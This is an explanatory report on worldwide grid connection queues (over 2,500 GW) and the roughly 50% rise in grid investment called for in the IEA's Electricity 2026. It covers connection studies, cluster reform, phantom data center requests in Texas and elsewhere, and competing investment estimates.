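# Grid connection queues and the grid investment gap in the IEA's Electricity 2026 report

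## What is a grid connection queue, and what did the IEA report say?

In February 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization in Paris that collects energy data and advises governments, published *Electricity 2026*, its yearly report on the world's electricity. According to the report, more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power plants, storage and large consumers such as data centers were stuck in grid connection queues worldwide. Yearly spending on grids, now USD 400 billion, would have to rise by about 50% by 2030 to meet demand.

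A connection queue is the list of projects that have asked a system operator for a grid connection and do not yet have one. Americans call it an interconnection queue. A system operator runs a transmission or distribution grid and studies connection requests. Each operator keeps its own list under its own rules, so the 2,500 GW is a total across many lists.

*Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the executive summary of the IEA's report, forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by an average of 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030. The IEA expects US demand to grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centers accounting for about half of the increase.

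### Power, energy and the yearly peak

Power is the rate at which electricity flows at a given moment. Engineers measure it in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time. A data center running at 100 MW for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours, and over the 8,760 hours of a year it uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's data centers used 416 TWh in 2024, according to *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by power engineers at Aalborg University. That is an average of about 47 GW over the year.

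Queues are measured in power because wires and transformers can carry only so much of it. The 2,500 GW in queues is about 29 times the record demand on the main Texas grid, which was 85.5 GW in 2023. The comparison is loose because the queue total includes both suppliers of power, called generation, and consumers of it, called load. A battery is load when it charges and generation when it discharges. A large load is a single customer with very high demand, such as a data center or a steelworks. Operators usually apply special rules to large loads above a set size in megawatts.

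Electricity travels from generators to users over two kinds of network. Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances at high voltage, which reduces losses because the same power needs less current. Transformers in substations then step the voltage down, and distribution lines carry the power to homes and businesses. The voltage that separates transmission from distribution varies from place to place. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a reference work from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, notes that California's three big utilities set it at 60, 69 and 115 kilovolts. The voltage at which a project connects determines whose queue it joins. In the US Midwest, a 10 MW load connecting to the distribution grid would probably need one study from the distribution utility and another from the owner of the transmission lines, often a different company. The regional operator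 would also have to see the results.

Engineers size all of this equipment for the busiest hour of the year. Wires store no electricity, so they must carry whatever customers are using at any moment. Current heats the equipment, and too much heat makes lines sag toward the ground and transformers age quickly or fail. A line that can carry the average load but not the peak is therefore too small, even if the peak lasts only a few hours. As a result, the IEA points out, grids often have a great deal of unused capacity the rest of the time.

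The usual way of calculating spare capacity ignores those quiet hours. As Song and colleagues describe it, the operator takes the thermal limit of the lines and substations, subtracts the capacity it has already allocated, and compares the remainder with the new customer's maximum demand at the annual peak. The calculation does not account for a customer's willingness to use less power at that hour. A grid can therefore have no spare capacity by this method even though half its capacity is unused on most nights. Non-firm connections can make use of that capacity because they allow the operator to limit the customer's power at certain times.

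### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer wants 200 MW for a data center in the United States. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) identified seven phases of the connection process, based on the few American procedures they judged complete, in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power engineers. Most places have only some of these phases. CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, lists six steps in *The 6 steps in our large load interconnection process*. They begin with intake and engineering analysis and continue after an agreement is signed.

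The developer first talks informally with the utility about the site, the size and the dates. It then submits a formal application with a deposit. The application includes the demand in megawatts, the location, electrical diagrams, computer models of the equipment and a schedule showing how the demand will grow over the years. In Texas, the developer of a load of 75 MW or more must also prove that it controls the land and pay a study fee of at least USD 100,000. The utility then quickly checks which voltage suits the project, what lines are nearby, and whether any known obstacle rules out the site.

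The system impact study comes next and largely determines what the connection will require. Engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and look for places where something exceeds its limit. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), from the operator of the main Texas grid, says the study aims to find the system's limitations and determine which new transmission facilities or operating limits would avoid violations. The criteria include the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

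It is not enough for the grid to cope when everything works. Under the N-1 rule, it must stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. So the engineers remove each important component from the model in turn, and check what happens to the rest under different levels of demand and different patterns of generation. They look for several kinds of trouble:

- **Thermal limits.** When one line fails, its power shifts at once to the neighboring lines, and one of those may overheat.
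- **Voltage limits.** A heavy load at the end of a long line pulls the local voltage down. Data centers can make this worse. As Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025), in *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, explain, their electronics hold power constant, so they draw more current as the voltage falls.
- **Short-circuit limits.** If a line touches the ground, a current far above normal flows until a circuit breaker opens. The breakers must be strong enough to interrupt it, and any generators on the data center's own site add to the current.
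- **Stability.** Simulations of the seconds after a disturbance show whether voltage and frequency settle down again.

Engineers used to pay little attention to stability when studying new loads, because they understood motors and heaters well. Data centers behave differently. In July 2024, after an ordinary grid fault in northern Virginia, about 60 data center facilities switched to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed more than 1,500 MW of load from the grid. Their protection equipment was set to disconnect after a certain number of voltage dips. Thomas and Matevosyan say that the models used in connection studies do not capture this behavior. They want a dynamic simulation for every large load, and a more detailed simulation of the electrical waveforms for loads that a screening test identifies. Zahedi and colleagues found that current practice falls short of this. All seven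 American utilities and operators they compared required power-flow and short-circuit studies, but most required waveform simulations only case by case.

The impact study lists the required upgrades, such as a new transformer, a stronger line or a larger breaker. A facilities study then develops engineering designs for those upgrades and gives the developer a credible cost estimate and construction schedule. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement on who builds what, who pays, when the work will finish and how the data center must operate.

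Construction and testing come next. Pacific Gas & Electric in California requires its staff to witness tests of the protective relays and breakers before it switches on the supply, a step engineers call energization. The site may not get full power on the same day. Southern Company, which owns utilities in the southeastern United States, treats first energization as the third of five milestones. It then checks that the site changes its demand by no more than 20 MW per minute before declaring the load fully ready.

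### Where a power plant's request differs

For a power plant, the study has to establish whether the lines can carry its power away, while for a data center the operator also has to consider supply. Loads have typically received firm service, which Kahrl and Frick define as service where the utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to meet the new demand reliably in all hours, builds what is missing, and charges the cost to all customers or to the new one. A data center can therefore end up waiting for a power plant that is itself in a queue. Some large customers buy their own power on the wholesale market, and the utility then has to provide only the wires.

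Power plants can also choose among types of grid service, while loads such as data centers have usually had to accept the required upgrades or withdraw. Under the standard rules of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, a plant's developer can pay for every upgrade that firm delivery requires, or accept access to the grid "as available", with lower connection costs and perhaps an earlier connection date. The developer can also use spare capacity at an existing connection point, or connect provisionally, with curtailment, until the upgrades are ready.

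FERC's Order 2003 set a standard procedure and contract for connecting power plants. Nothing equivalent exists for loads, whose requests have traditionally gone to the local utility under that utility's own rules. The size at which a load counts as large also varies. It is 75 MW in Texas, 50 MW at Southern Company, and 80 MW in New York for connections below 115 kilovolts. Thomas and Matevosyan report that some developers in New York have split projects into pieces of about 35 MW to stay under the threshold.

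Most load procedures were written when a large request meant less than 50 to 100 MW, so they often do not require the data needed for a good study. Engineers fill the gaps with assumptions. Overly cautious assumptions lead to a refusal or a bill for upgrades the grid does not need, while overly generous ones lead the operator to connect a load it may be unable to handle. Grid planners also told NERC that developers often supply information late or change their plans, forcing repeated studies.

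### What happens when an applicant withdraws

A repeated study, or restudy, can also hit a developer who has changed nothing. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

A substation has two transformers of 300 MW each. Together they could carry 600 MW, but under the N-1 rule the operator must plan for the failure of one, after which the other carries everything. The firm capacity is therefore 300 MW. Existing customers reach 220 MW at their peak, which leaves 80 MW for newcomers. (A real study would also allow for short overloads and for moving some customers to a neighboring substation.)

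Three companies apply, in this order. Applicant A wants 60 MW, which would raise the peak to 280 MW. That is within the 300 MW limit, so A needs no upgrade. Applicant B wants 100 MW, which would raise the peak to 380 MW, well over the limit, so the operator puts a third 300 MW transformer on B's upgrade list. With three transformers, the failure of one leaves two, so firm capacity doubles from 300 to 600 MW. Applicant C wants 150 MW, which would raise the peak to 530 MW. That is within the new limit, so C's study lists no upgrade.

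In this first-come, first-served queue, the operator studies requests one at a time and assumes in each study that everyone further ahead will build. Suppose the transformer costs USD 31 million and the applicant who triggers an upgrade pays for it. (Actual payment rules vary considerably, especially for loads.) B owes USD 31 million and C owes nothing. If C had applied a day before B, C would owe the whole sum and B nothing, although the two projects and the substation would be unchanged.

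Now B withdraws, perhaps because of that bill, and the plan no longer includes the third transformer. The existing customers, A and C would together reach 430 MW, against a firm capacity of 300 MW. C's result is no longer valid, so the operator must restudy C, which now has to pay for the transformer and wait for it to be built.

C may decide to leave too. If a fourth applicant, D, is next in the queue and has requested 50 MW, the peak without B and C would be 330 MW, still 30 MW over the limit. D would then have to pay for the transformer, at USD 0.62 million per megawatt requested, compared with USD 0.31 million for B. One withdrawal can therefore lead the next project to withdraw, and the cost per megawatt rises if the project left to pay is smaller.

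American queues for power plants show this pattern. The IEA found that developers often withdraw projects, particularly when restudies change the scope of the upgrades or the connection date. *Right on Queue*, a November 2026 analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, goes further and says that developers eventually withdraw most projects. The reasons it gives include unpredictable network costs, permits and control of the site, so the example is only part of the explanation.

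Another weakness of first-come, first-served is that it rewards early filing, because an early place gives a claim on whatever capacity is left, such as the 80 MW in the example. Song and colleagues describe applicants who rushed to file to secure priority. Where a place costs little, it makes sense to file before the project is ready, which adds requests that may later drop out.

### Studying requests in clusters

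The one-by-one method worked well enough while US operators handled a modest number of requests each year, many of them for large hydropower, nuclear, coal and gas plants. By the end of 2022, US queues held more than 10,000 active requests from generation and storage projects. Operators completed 2,179 connection studies that year and issued 68% of them late. These figures come from FERC's *Explainer Interconnection Final Rule*, which explains the reform the regulator adopted in July 2023 as Order No. 2023.

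The order replaced one-by-one studies of power plants with cluster studies. The operator studies a group of requests together within 150 days, then moves on to the facilities study. Projects in a cluster share the cost of each upgrade according to how much each contributes to the need for it, as determined by a technical analysis. FERC calls this the proportional impact method. At a single substation, where every extra megawatt loads the transformers equally, projects pay in proportion to their size. If the operator treated A, B and C as a cluster, the three would add 310 MW and share the USD 31 million at USD 0.1 million per megawatt.

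| Who pays for the third transformer (USD million) | A (60 MW) | B (100 MW) | C (150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, all three stay | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| One by one, B withdraws | 0 | – | 31 |
| Cluster, all three stay | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Cluster, B withdraws | 8.9 | – | 22.1 |

When B leaves the cluster, C's bill rises by about USD 7 million instead of 31 million, and the date on which C applied no longer matters. This is better for C, but A, which would have fitted into the old substation without any upgrade, now pays for a transformer and carries part of the risk that B will leave. The operator may still have to study the cluster again if a major project drops out, and FERC's order provides for that.

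For this reason the order also makes entering and leaving the queue more expensive. A power plant developer must show control of 90% of the site when applying and 100% when signing the agreement for the facilities study. The developer must also pay a further deposit at each stage of the cluster study, based at first on the plant's size and later on its share of the upgrade costs. A developer who withdraws pays a penalty if the withdrawal materially affects the cost or timing of other projects with an equal or lower place in the queue. B's withdrawal would meet that test. FERC calls the combination of clusters and entry conditions "first-ready, first-served".

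Order No. 2023 covers power plants and storage but not data centers. Most American utilities have studied loads individually, and Thomas and Matevosyan expect this to become a serious bottleneck as the queues grow. They recommend studying requests in clusters once the number passes a set level. Texas has gone furthest toward group studies. In March 2026 ERCOT had 551 large-load requests and planned to begin its first group study, called Batch Zero, that July.

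A faster study shortens only part of the wait. American Transmission Company, which owns high-voltage lines in and around Wisconsin, expects planning and studies for a new load to take 6 to 18 months. Kahrl and Frick report that the company allows another 18 to 60 months for construction if the connection requires a line extension.

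## What is in the 2,500 GW, and how much of it will be built?

About two-thirds of the total is renewable power plants. The IEA counted at least 1,700 GW of them in connection queues in 2025, together with more than 600 GW of batteries and at least 150 GW of data centers. Data centers thus make up about 6% of the 2,500 GW. That is little beside the solar and wind farms but a lot for the industry itself, since all the world's data centers drew an average of about 47 GW in 2024. (Developers request enough power for their busiest hour, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth.)

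The three figures add up to 2,450 GW, and each is a minimum, which presumably explains the IEA's total of "over 2,500". The IEA also mentions vehicle charging and large industrial sites waiting to connect but gives no number for them. The total also leaves out gas and nuclear plants, although US queues alone held 253 GW of gas plants at the end of 2025.

### What counts as an advanced stage

All three figures cover what the IEA calls advanced-stage projects. These are either still under review or late-stage, meaning they are far along in the connection process and, in the IEA's view, highly likely to be finished. The figures exclude early-stage projects and those unlikely to be built.

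Operators do not sort their lists this way. The classes in ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), for example, run from "no studies submitted" to "observed energized", which means the site is already running. Anyone who adds up such lists across countries has to decide which local classes count as advanced.

The IEA calls its data "indicative for 2025" because queue numbers change from month to month as projects progress, developers cancel and operators reassess. In the United States, developers withdrew more than 750 GW of power plants and batteries during 2025, an average of over 60 GW a month.

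Earlier IEA counts covered different sets of projects, so the headline numbers are hard to compare. In 2023 the IEA found at least 3,000 GW of renewable projects in queues, including 1,500 GW at advanced stages (*Modern, smart and expanded grids are essential for successful energy transitions*). The 2024 figure was 1,650 GW of solar and wind at advanced stages (*Building the Future Transmission Grid*, 2025).

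| IEA count (GW) | All renewable requests | Advanced-stage renewables | Advanced-stage batteries | Advanced-stage data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | at least 3,000 | 1,500 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | 1,650 (solar and wind) | – | – |
| 2025 | – | at least 1,700 | more than 600 | at least 150 |

Capacity in the advanced-stage column, the closest thing to a consistent series, rose by about 13% in two years. The drop from 3,000 GW in 2023 to 2,500 GW in *Electricity 2026* therefore does not necessarily mean that queues have shrunk.

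These counts are also incomplete. For its 2023 figure, the IEA had queue data only from countries with half of the world's wind and solar capacity, and it thought the true number was probably higher. PV Tech, a solar trade publication, named twelve countries behind the figure of nearly 3,000 GW, and China was not among them.

Two other figures suggest that the 2025 count is about the right size. *Grid bottlenecks keeping 1700GW of renewables ‘in the queue’* (Ross, 2025) reported that Fatih Birol, the IEA's director, was already using the 1,700 GW figure in October 2025 and expected the world to install 750 GW of renewables that year. At that pace, the advanced-stage projects would take a little over two years to build. According to pv magazine's *IRENA proposes global electrification target of 35% by 2035* (2026), the International Renewable Energy Agency, a separate intergovernmental body,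 put solar, storage and wind in queues at up to 2,500 GW. That is close to the IEA's 2,300 GW for renewables and batteries, though the two agencies may have relied on some of the same lists.

### Why US queues alone come close to the world total

US queues held 2,061 GW of power plants and storage at the end of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's yearly count. That equals 82% of the IEA's world total. It is also far more than the roughly 1,280 GW of power plants that the United States has today, a comparison made in *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026).

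The two totals are close because Berkeley Lab counts every active request, even at an early stage, and includes gas plants. Solar, wind and storage make up 1,742 GW of its total. Developers had a signed or draft connection agreement for about a third of the solar and wind and 22% of the storage, roughly 485 GW in total. That would be about a fifth of the IEA's 2,300 GW of renewables and batteries, a more believable share for one country. The IEA's figure for the United States may be higher because it also includes projects still under review.

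The figure for batteries depends heavily on which projects are counted. Berkeley Lab found 749 GW of storage in US queues, while the IEA's chart of late-stage batteries shows less than 90 GW for the United States.

Even analysts who count every request get different totals. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, tracked 1,740 GW in US queues for June 2026. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from Interconnection.fyi, which compiles the data with Berkeley Lab, gave 1,919 GW for the end of that month. The 179 GW difference is larger than the IEA's entire figure for data centers. Some of the disagreement comes from sites that combine a power plant with a battery. Heidari added up the individual records in Berkeley Lab's data and got about 1,865 GW. The lab's own total is 2,061 GW because it adds an estimate for batteries at these sites.

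These totals have been falling. US queues peaked at nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 and shrank by about a fifth over the next two years, while the IEA's count of advanced-stage renewables rose. California's queue fell by half, from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, and the batteries in it fell from 146 GW to 43 GW. A second analysis by S&P Global (2026) attributes reductions like this to queue reform, pauses in studies and stricter rules that made developers show their projects were still active. A queue can therefore shrink because the operator has removed inactive projects, so a smaller queue is weak evidence by itself that anyone has built more grid.

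### How many power plants and batteries get built

By the end of 2025, developers had brought into operation 13% of the power plant and storage capacity they had applied to connect in the United States between 2000 and 2020. They had withdrawn about 76%, and most of the rest was still waiting. About 19% of the projects reached operation, so these were smaller than average. Heidari reports completion rates by capacity of 17% for gas, 15% for wind, 10% for solar and 8% for batteries.

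The IEA gives the same 8% figure for batteries, based on connection requests made from 2000 to 2019 and what had been built by the end of 2024. It adds that projects that have had little development work may inflate such queues.

Many developers who withdraw intended to build but left when they saw the connection cost, so a 13% completion rate does not prove that the other 87% of requests were phantom projects (speculative or duplicate requests that no one expects to build). Heidari cites Gorman and colleagues (2025), who found that operators had quoted withdrawn projects an average of USD 373 per kilowatt for their connection, against USD 73 for completed ones. For a 100 MW plant, that is about USD 37 million against USD 7 million. Some of those developers may have filed at several sites to find out which was cheapest, in which case the expensive requests were speculative. The data do not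 separate these requests from the ones developers intended to build.

One project's withdrawal may also lead others to withdraw, because it can raise the bill for those that remain. Heidari studied withdrawals in seven US regions and found that they cluster in time far more than they would by chance. In the largest burst, withdrawals reached 67 times the region's monthly average. But the biggest bursts fell on dates set by the cluster-study calendar, when many developers have to decide at once, so much of the clustering probably has other causes than earlier withdrawals. Heidari also tested more directly whether projects that entered a queue together tend to leave together. The result was significant in only four of the seven regions, and the effect was at most 1.8 percentage points. On this evidence, withdrawals do trigger further withdrawals, but this explains only a small part of the attrition.

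In the United States, developers withdraw more than 40% of projects that have already signed a connection agreement. That rate is hard to reconcile with the IEA's description of late-stage projects as highly likely to be completed. If the rest of the world resembled the United States, less than 60% of the 2,300 GW of renewables and batteries would reach operation, or less than about 1,400 GW. This rough estimate could be too high, because many of the IEA's projects have not yet reached a signed agreement, or too low, because countries with stricter entry rules may lose fewer projects.

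Germany shows how a queue can grow when applying is cheap and a technology suddenly becomes attractive. In 2024 alone, network operators there received 9,710 requests to connect batteries at medium voltage or above, totalling around 400 GW, or about two-thirds of the advanced-stage battery capacity that the IEA counted worldwide. The German figures come from the federal regulator, BNetzA, which has little reason to exaggerate them. The claim that a significant share are phantom projects comes from the network operators, who have to study all the requests and would benefit from stricter rules. One of them, Amprion, has since provided some support for the claim. It introduced a fee of EUR 50,000 per application and reported that developers were no longer pursuing 65% of the battery projects in its queue.

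### How many data center requests are real

For data centers the evidence is younger and thinner. The IEA cites three estimates, and in each of them the serious projects come to about a fifth of the requests:

| | Requested | Serious projects | Share | How the estimate defines a serious project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | about 20% | Materializes in the short to medium term |
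| Australia | 44 GW | 8 GW | 18% | Likely to enter service |
| Brazil | 26 GW | 6 GW | 23% | Under review or at a late stage in November 2025 |

The three estimates measure different things, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The Brazilian estimate describes where projects stand in the process and does not forecast how many will be built. In the American estimate, a data center that opens in ten years would probably count as a failure, even if its developer was serious all along.

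The estimates also come from organizations with different interests. Oxford Economics, a consulting company, produced the Australian figures for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon needs grid connections for its own data centers, so it gains if operators remove competitors' speculative projects from the queue. It also gains if the public believes the industry will need less power than the queue suggests. The 8 GW estimate may still be right, but one from the grid operator would carry more weight. The Brazilian figures come from EPE, the government's energy research office, which has no data centers of its own.

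The IEA made the US estimate itself, from data reported by utilities. Its chart of data center queues at nine utilities draws on company disclosures, newspapers and the trade press. Utilities have a reason to announce long queues. Regulated grid companies earn a return on what they invest, and a long queue is a sign to shareholders that there will be plenty to build.

The IEA describes developers who reserve more capacity than their project requires, keep a request alive after the project has stalled, or file duplicate requests. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies to three utilities, planning to build wherever it gets power first. The queues then contain 1,500 MW of requested demand, and at least two-thirds of it will never appear, though each request can look serious to the utility that receives it.

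Multiplying the IEA's 150 GW of data centers by 20% gives 30 GW, which is probably too low an estimate of how much will be built. The 20% rate applies to all requests, including those from developers who have done little more than fill in a form. The IEA has already removed early-stage and unlikely projects from the 150 GW, so applying the rate to it would discount those projects twice. (The 20% rate is separate from the IEA's estimate that grid congestion could delay a fifth of data center construction worldwide.) The completion rate for advanced-stage data centers is probably well above 20% and below 100%, but these sources do not narrow it further. Most large data center requests are too recent to have a completion record like that of power plants.

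### Texas, the extreme case

In June 2026, ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large loads, about five times its record demand at the time, and nearly 90% of that came from data centers (ERCOT, 2026). By the end of July the queue had reached about 474 GW, according to *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate (Vegas, 2026). Data centers in Texas alone had therefore requested nearly three times the IEA's 150 GW for the whole world, which again shows how much the IEA's filter removes.

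The queue's rapid growth is a reason to doubt how much of it will be built. ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It then doubled in about eight months. Actual demand grew much more slowly, with the June peak rising from 77.4 GW in 2025 to 82.8 GW in 2026 (ERCOT, 2026).

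Until the rules changed that summer, a developer could join the queue by submitting an information form. Cobler (2026) reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* that ERCOT considered its official demand forecasts wrong because so many data centers had requested connections prematurely. Meeting those forecasts would have required Texas to more than quadruple its electricity production in six years.

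ERCOT expected about 3.9 GW of large loads to start drawing power in the last quarter of 2026, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, a paper for ERCOT's board (Billo, 2026). At that rate, connecting 438 GW would take 28 years.

Requests are largest relative to existing demand at Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas and much of north and west Texas. Its parent company, Sempra (2025), told investors that at the end of September 2025 Oncor had over 600 requests from large customers, including about 210 GW from data centers and over 16 GW from other industries. Oncor's system peak, the most power its customers use at once, is 31 GW, so the data center requests alone were almost seven times that peak.

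Oncor's 226 GW also matches ERCOT's total for the entire Texas grid two months later. Other Texas utilities had large requests of their own, so Oncor and ERCOT cannot have used the same counting rules. Oncor was probably counting inquiries that had not yet reached ERCOT.

In November 2025, Oncor reported holding about USD 2.8 billion in collateral from power plants and large customers. Even if all of it had come from the large customers, it would be only about USD 12,000 per megawatt they requested.

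Entry conditions have since begun to filter out less serious projects. To enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, a project needed an approved earlier study and a computer model of its electrical behavior. In the preliminary results that Vegas presented, 274 GW had no qualifying study and another 20 GW had a study but no model, which left about 205 GW eligible. At Oncor, Sempra (2026) expected about 44 GW to qualify, including 8 GW for customers who were already connected and still increasing their use. The 44 GW is 19% of the requests Oncor had reported the previous autumn, again about a fifth, although the two figures have different dates and definitions.

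Eligible projects can still fail. The 205 GW is more than twice the record of 91 GW that the Texas grid set in July 2026, and developers seem unlikely to build all of it by 2032, the last year the study covers. Enverus, an energy data company, examined 197 projects and expected only 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, to enter Batch Zero. ERCOT's preliminary list contained 326 eligible projects, so Enverus was either too strict or looking at too small a sample. Its estimate may still be closer to what developers build.

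Texas politicians also have doubts about the queue. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in it, and ERCOT delayed its review of Batch Zero as a result (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers must disclose who owns and finances each project and how it affects water and the local community, or risk losing access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

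### Shortages behind an inflated queue

On the evidence above, neither the 2,500 GW nor any national queue is a forecast of what the grid will need to carry. Building enough grid for every request in Texas or Germany would waste an enormous amount of money, and other customers might have to pay for it.

Phantom projects still delay real ones, because in a first-come, first-served queue, a request that exists only on paper takes up spare capacity just as a real one does. The IEA calls this virtual grid saturation. A serious developer further back waits just as long as if the grid were full, but removing the phantom project frees the capacity at once, without any construction.

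If operators have promised most of a substation's capacity to projects that will never be built, removing those requests may free enough room for new projects. But where existing customers already fill the lines at the peak, the next real project will still need an upgrade. National totals don't show where each case applies, because the limits are local. Even if developers built only a fifth of the projects requesting connection at Oncor, the utility would have to more than double the peak demand its system can serve.

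Queues also leave out some demand. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) covers proposed connections to transmission lines, according to its abstract, so it excludes smaller projects on distribution grids. Data centers that never connect to the grid are also missing. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that such sites in Texas fall outside ERCOT's process. Enverus identified 23 Texas projects, totaling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the queue by planning their own power supply.

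Across the US, developers planned a much larger 189 GW of gas-fired capacity at data center sites by mid-2026, about twice as much as six months earlier, according to Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, as reported in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Some of this is demand that a shorter queue would have brought to the grid. Adding it to the queue totals could count some demand twice, because a developer may plan its own gas plant and keep a connection request open at the same time. The gas plans are also no more certain than the queues. Jenny Martos, who wrote the Global Energy Monitor report, considers it nearly impossible to tell which proposals have a real chance of being built.

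## How large is the gap in grid investment?

In the executive summary of *Electricity 2026*, the IEA calls for annual grid investment to rise by roughly 50% from "today's USD 400 billion", which would bring it to about USD 600 billion in 2030. The IEA links this figure to forecast electricity demand, not to the connection queues, so phantom projects do not inflate it directly.

A 50% rise over five years is 8.4% a year at a constant growth rate. Spending would reach USD 434 billion in 2026 and USD 553 billion in 2029. Over the five years, grid companies would invest about USD 570 billion more than if spending had stayed at USD 400 billion a year.

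The "investment gap" often reported in headlines is the difference between what companies spend now and the spending a forecast requires later. It does not mean that anyone has tried and failed to raise the money, and some companies already have plans that cover part of it.

At the IEA's forecast of 3.6% a year, world electricity demand would grow by about 19% over the same five years, far less than the 50% rise in grid spending. Spending has to rise faster because it pays mainly for changes to the grid. A grid company whose customers use the same amount every year only has to replace worn-out equipment. When demand grows, it also has to expand the grid, at a cost that depends on how much demand is added each year. The IEA expects yearly demand growth to be 50% higher on average than in the previous decade. That is consistent with the 50% rise in spending, but the match may be a coincidence,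 since the executive summary does not show how the investment figure was derived.

### What grid companies spend the money on

The IEA compiles its investment series largely from the financial statements of transmission and distribution companies, according to its yearly survey of energy spending, *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). Grid investment therefore covers power lines, cables, transformers and substations, and the digital equipment that monitors and controls them. The IEA counts large batteries separately, at more than USD 100 billion in 2026, and includes vehicle chargers under transport. The total probably also excludes any substation that a data center owner builds on its own site, because it would not appear in a grid company's accounts.

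Much of this spending does not add capacity for projects waiting to connect. European utilities put an estimated 25–40% of their capital spending into modernizing their networks and protecting them against storms, floods and other disruptions. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, spends 40% of its yearly budget on renewing the grid.

Grid spending can rise without a matching rise in capacity, as in California. The state planned to invest an average of USD 16.5 billion a year in its grids in 2025 and 2026, according to *Significant Investment Needed to Ready the Global Power Grid for Net Zero* (2024), a summary of a study by BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research company. That was more than the USD 14 billion a year in BloombergNEF's net-zero scenario. The extra money was largely for resilience, such as burying power lines to reduce the risk of wildfires, which may not increase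 the amount of power they can carry.

### USD 600 billion or USD 800 billion?

The figure USD 800 billion a year by 2030 sometimes appears alongside the IEA's report, but neither the executive summary nor the Grids chapter contains it. It most likely comes from the same BloombergNEF study from December 2024, which put the need at USD 811 billion a year by 2030 in its Net Zero Scenario, in which wind and solar supply three-quarters of the world's electricity by 2050. Many of the new plants are far from cities, so the world's transmission grid doubles in length.

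BloombergNEF also modeled a slower transition, the Economic Transition Scenario, in which costs drive the choice of technology. Annual grid spending in this scenario reaches USD 483 billion by 2030. BloombergNEF's higher estimate for the same year is 68% above that. An estimate of the investment needed is therefore of little use unless the scenario is stated.

The IEA's estimate for 2030 has hardly changed since 2023, when its *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link* called for investment to double to more than USD 600 billion a year. That implies a starting point of around USD 300 billion. BloombergNEF's numbers imply nearly the same, with average spending of USD 306 billion from 2020 to 2023, since its USD 483 billion is 58% above that average. The percentage in *Electricity 2026* is smaller mainly because spending had already risen by a third.

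More recent forecasts look further ahead. *COP31 Electrification Target Exposes $480 Billion Annual Power Grid Investment Gap* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that a special IEA study from September 2026 puts the grid investment needed at USD 930 billion a year by 2035. The estimate assumes rapid electrification of transport, heating and industry, and a power mix on course for net-zero emissions. *Electric Vehicles Remain Key Driver for Grid Investment Despite Data Center Boom* (Aminoff) reports that BloombergNEF's updated economics-led scenario now requires USD 15.8 trillion by 2050, an average of a little over USD 600 billion a year. Spending in the 2040s may raise that average, so it is not a reliable forecast for 2030.

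| Scenario and date of the estimate | Grid investment needed (USD billion a year) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clean energy transition, 2023 | more than 600 | 2030 |
| Economics-led transition, December 2024 | 483 | 2030 |
| Net zero, December 2024 | 811 | 2030 |
| Forecast electricity demand, February 2026 | about 600 | 2030 |
| Economics-led transition, updated | a little over 600 | average to 2050 |
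| High electrification, September 2026 | 930 | 2035 |

Differences in scope and price year also affect these figures, though probably less than the choice of scenario. Each organization defines grid spending differently, and a dollar in a 2023 estimate bought more equipment than a dollar in a 2026 one. The figures in the table are therefore not comparable to within USD 50 billion.

### The starting point has moved

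In May 2026, three months after *Electricity 2026*, the IEA reported in *World Energy Investment 2026* that grid spending had grown by USD 45 billion in 2025, to nearly USD 450 billion. Spending in 2024 was therefore about USD 405 billion, so "today's USD 400 billion" looks like the 2024 level, or an early estimate for 2025 that turned out too low. Neither possibility requires a change in what the IEA counts. *World Energy Investment 2026* uses 2025 dollars, but restating USD 400 billion in the dollars of one year later would typically add only about USD 10 billion, which is too little to explain the difference by itself.

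Spending then accelerated. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, the press release for the May report, puts grid investment at close to USD 550 billion in 2026, up nearly 20%. The report's chapter on grids gives a rise of 17%, which would bring the total to about USD 525 billion. Both figures are estimates made before the year was half over, but the IEA considers about three-quarters of all energy investment expected in 2026 to be locked in by earlier decisions, so a large error seems unlikely.

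If companies had raised grid investment steadily from USD 400 billion to USD 600 billion, they would have reached USD 550 billion only in 2029. They are about three years ahead of that pace.

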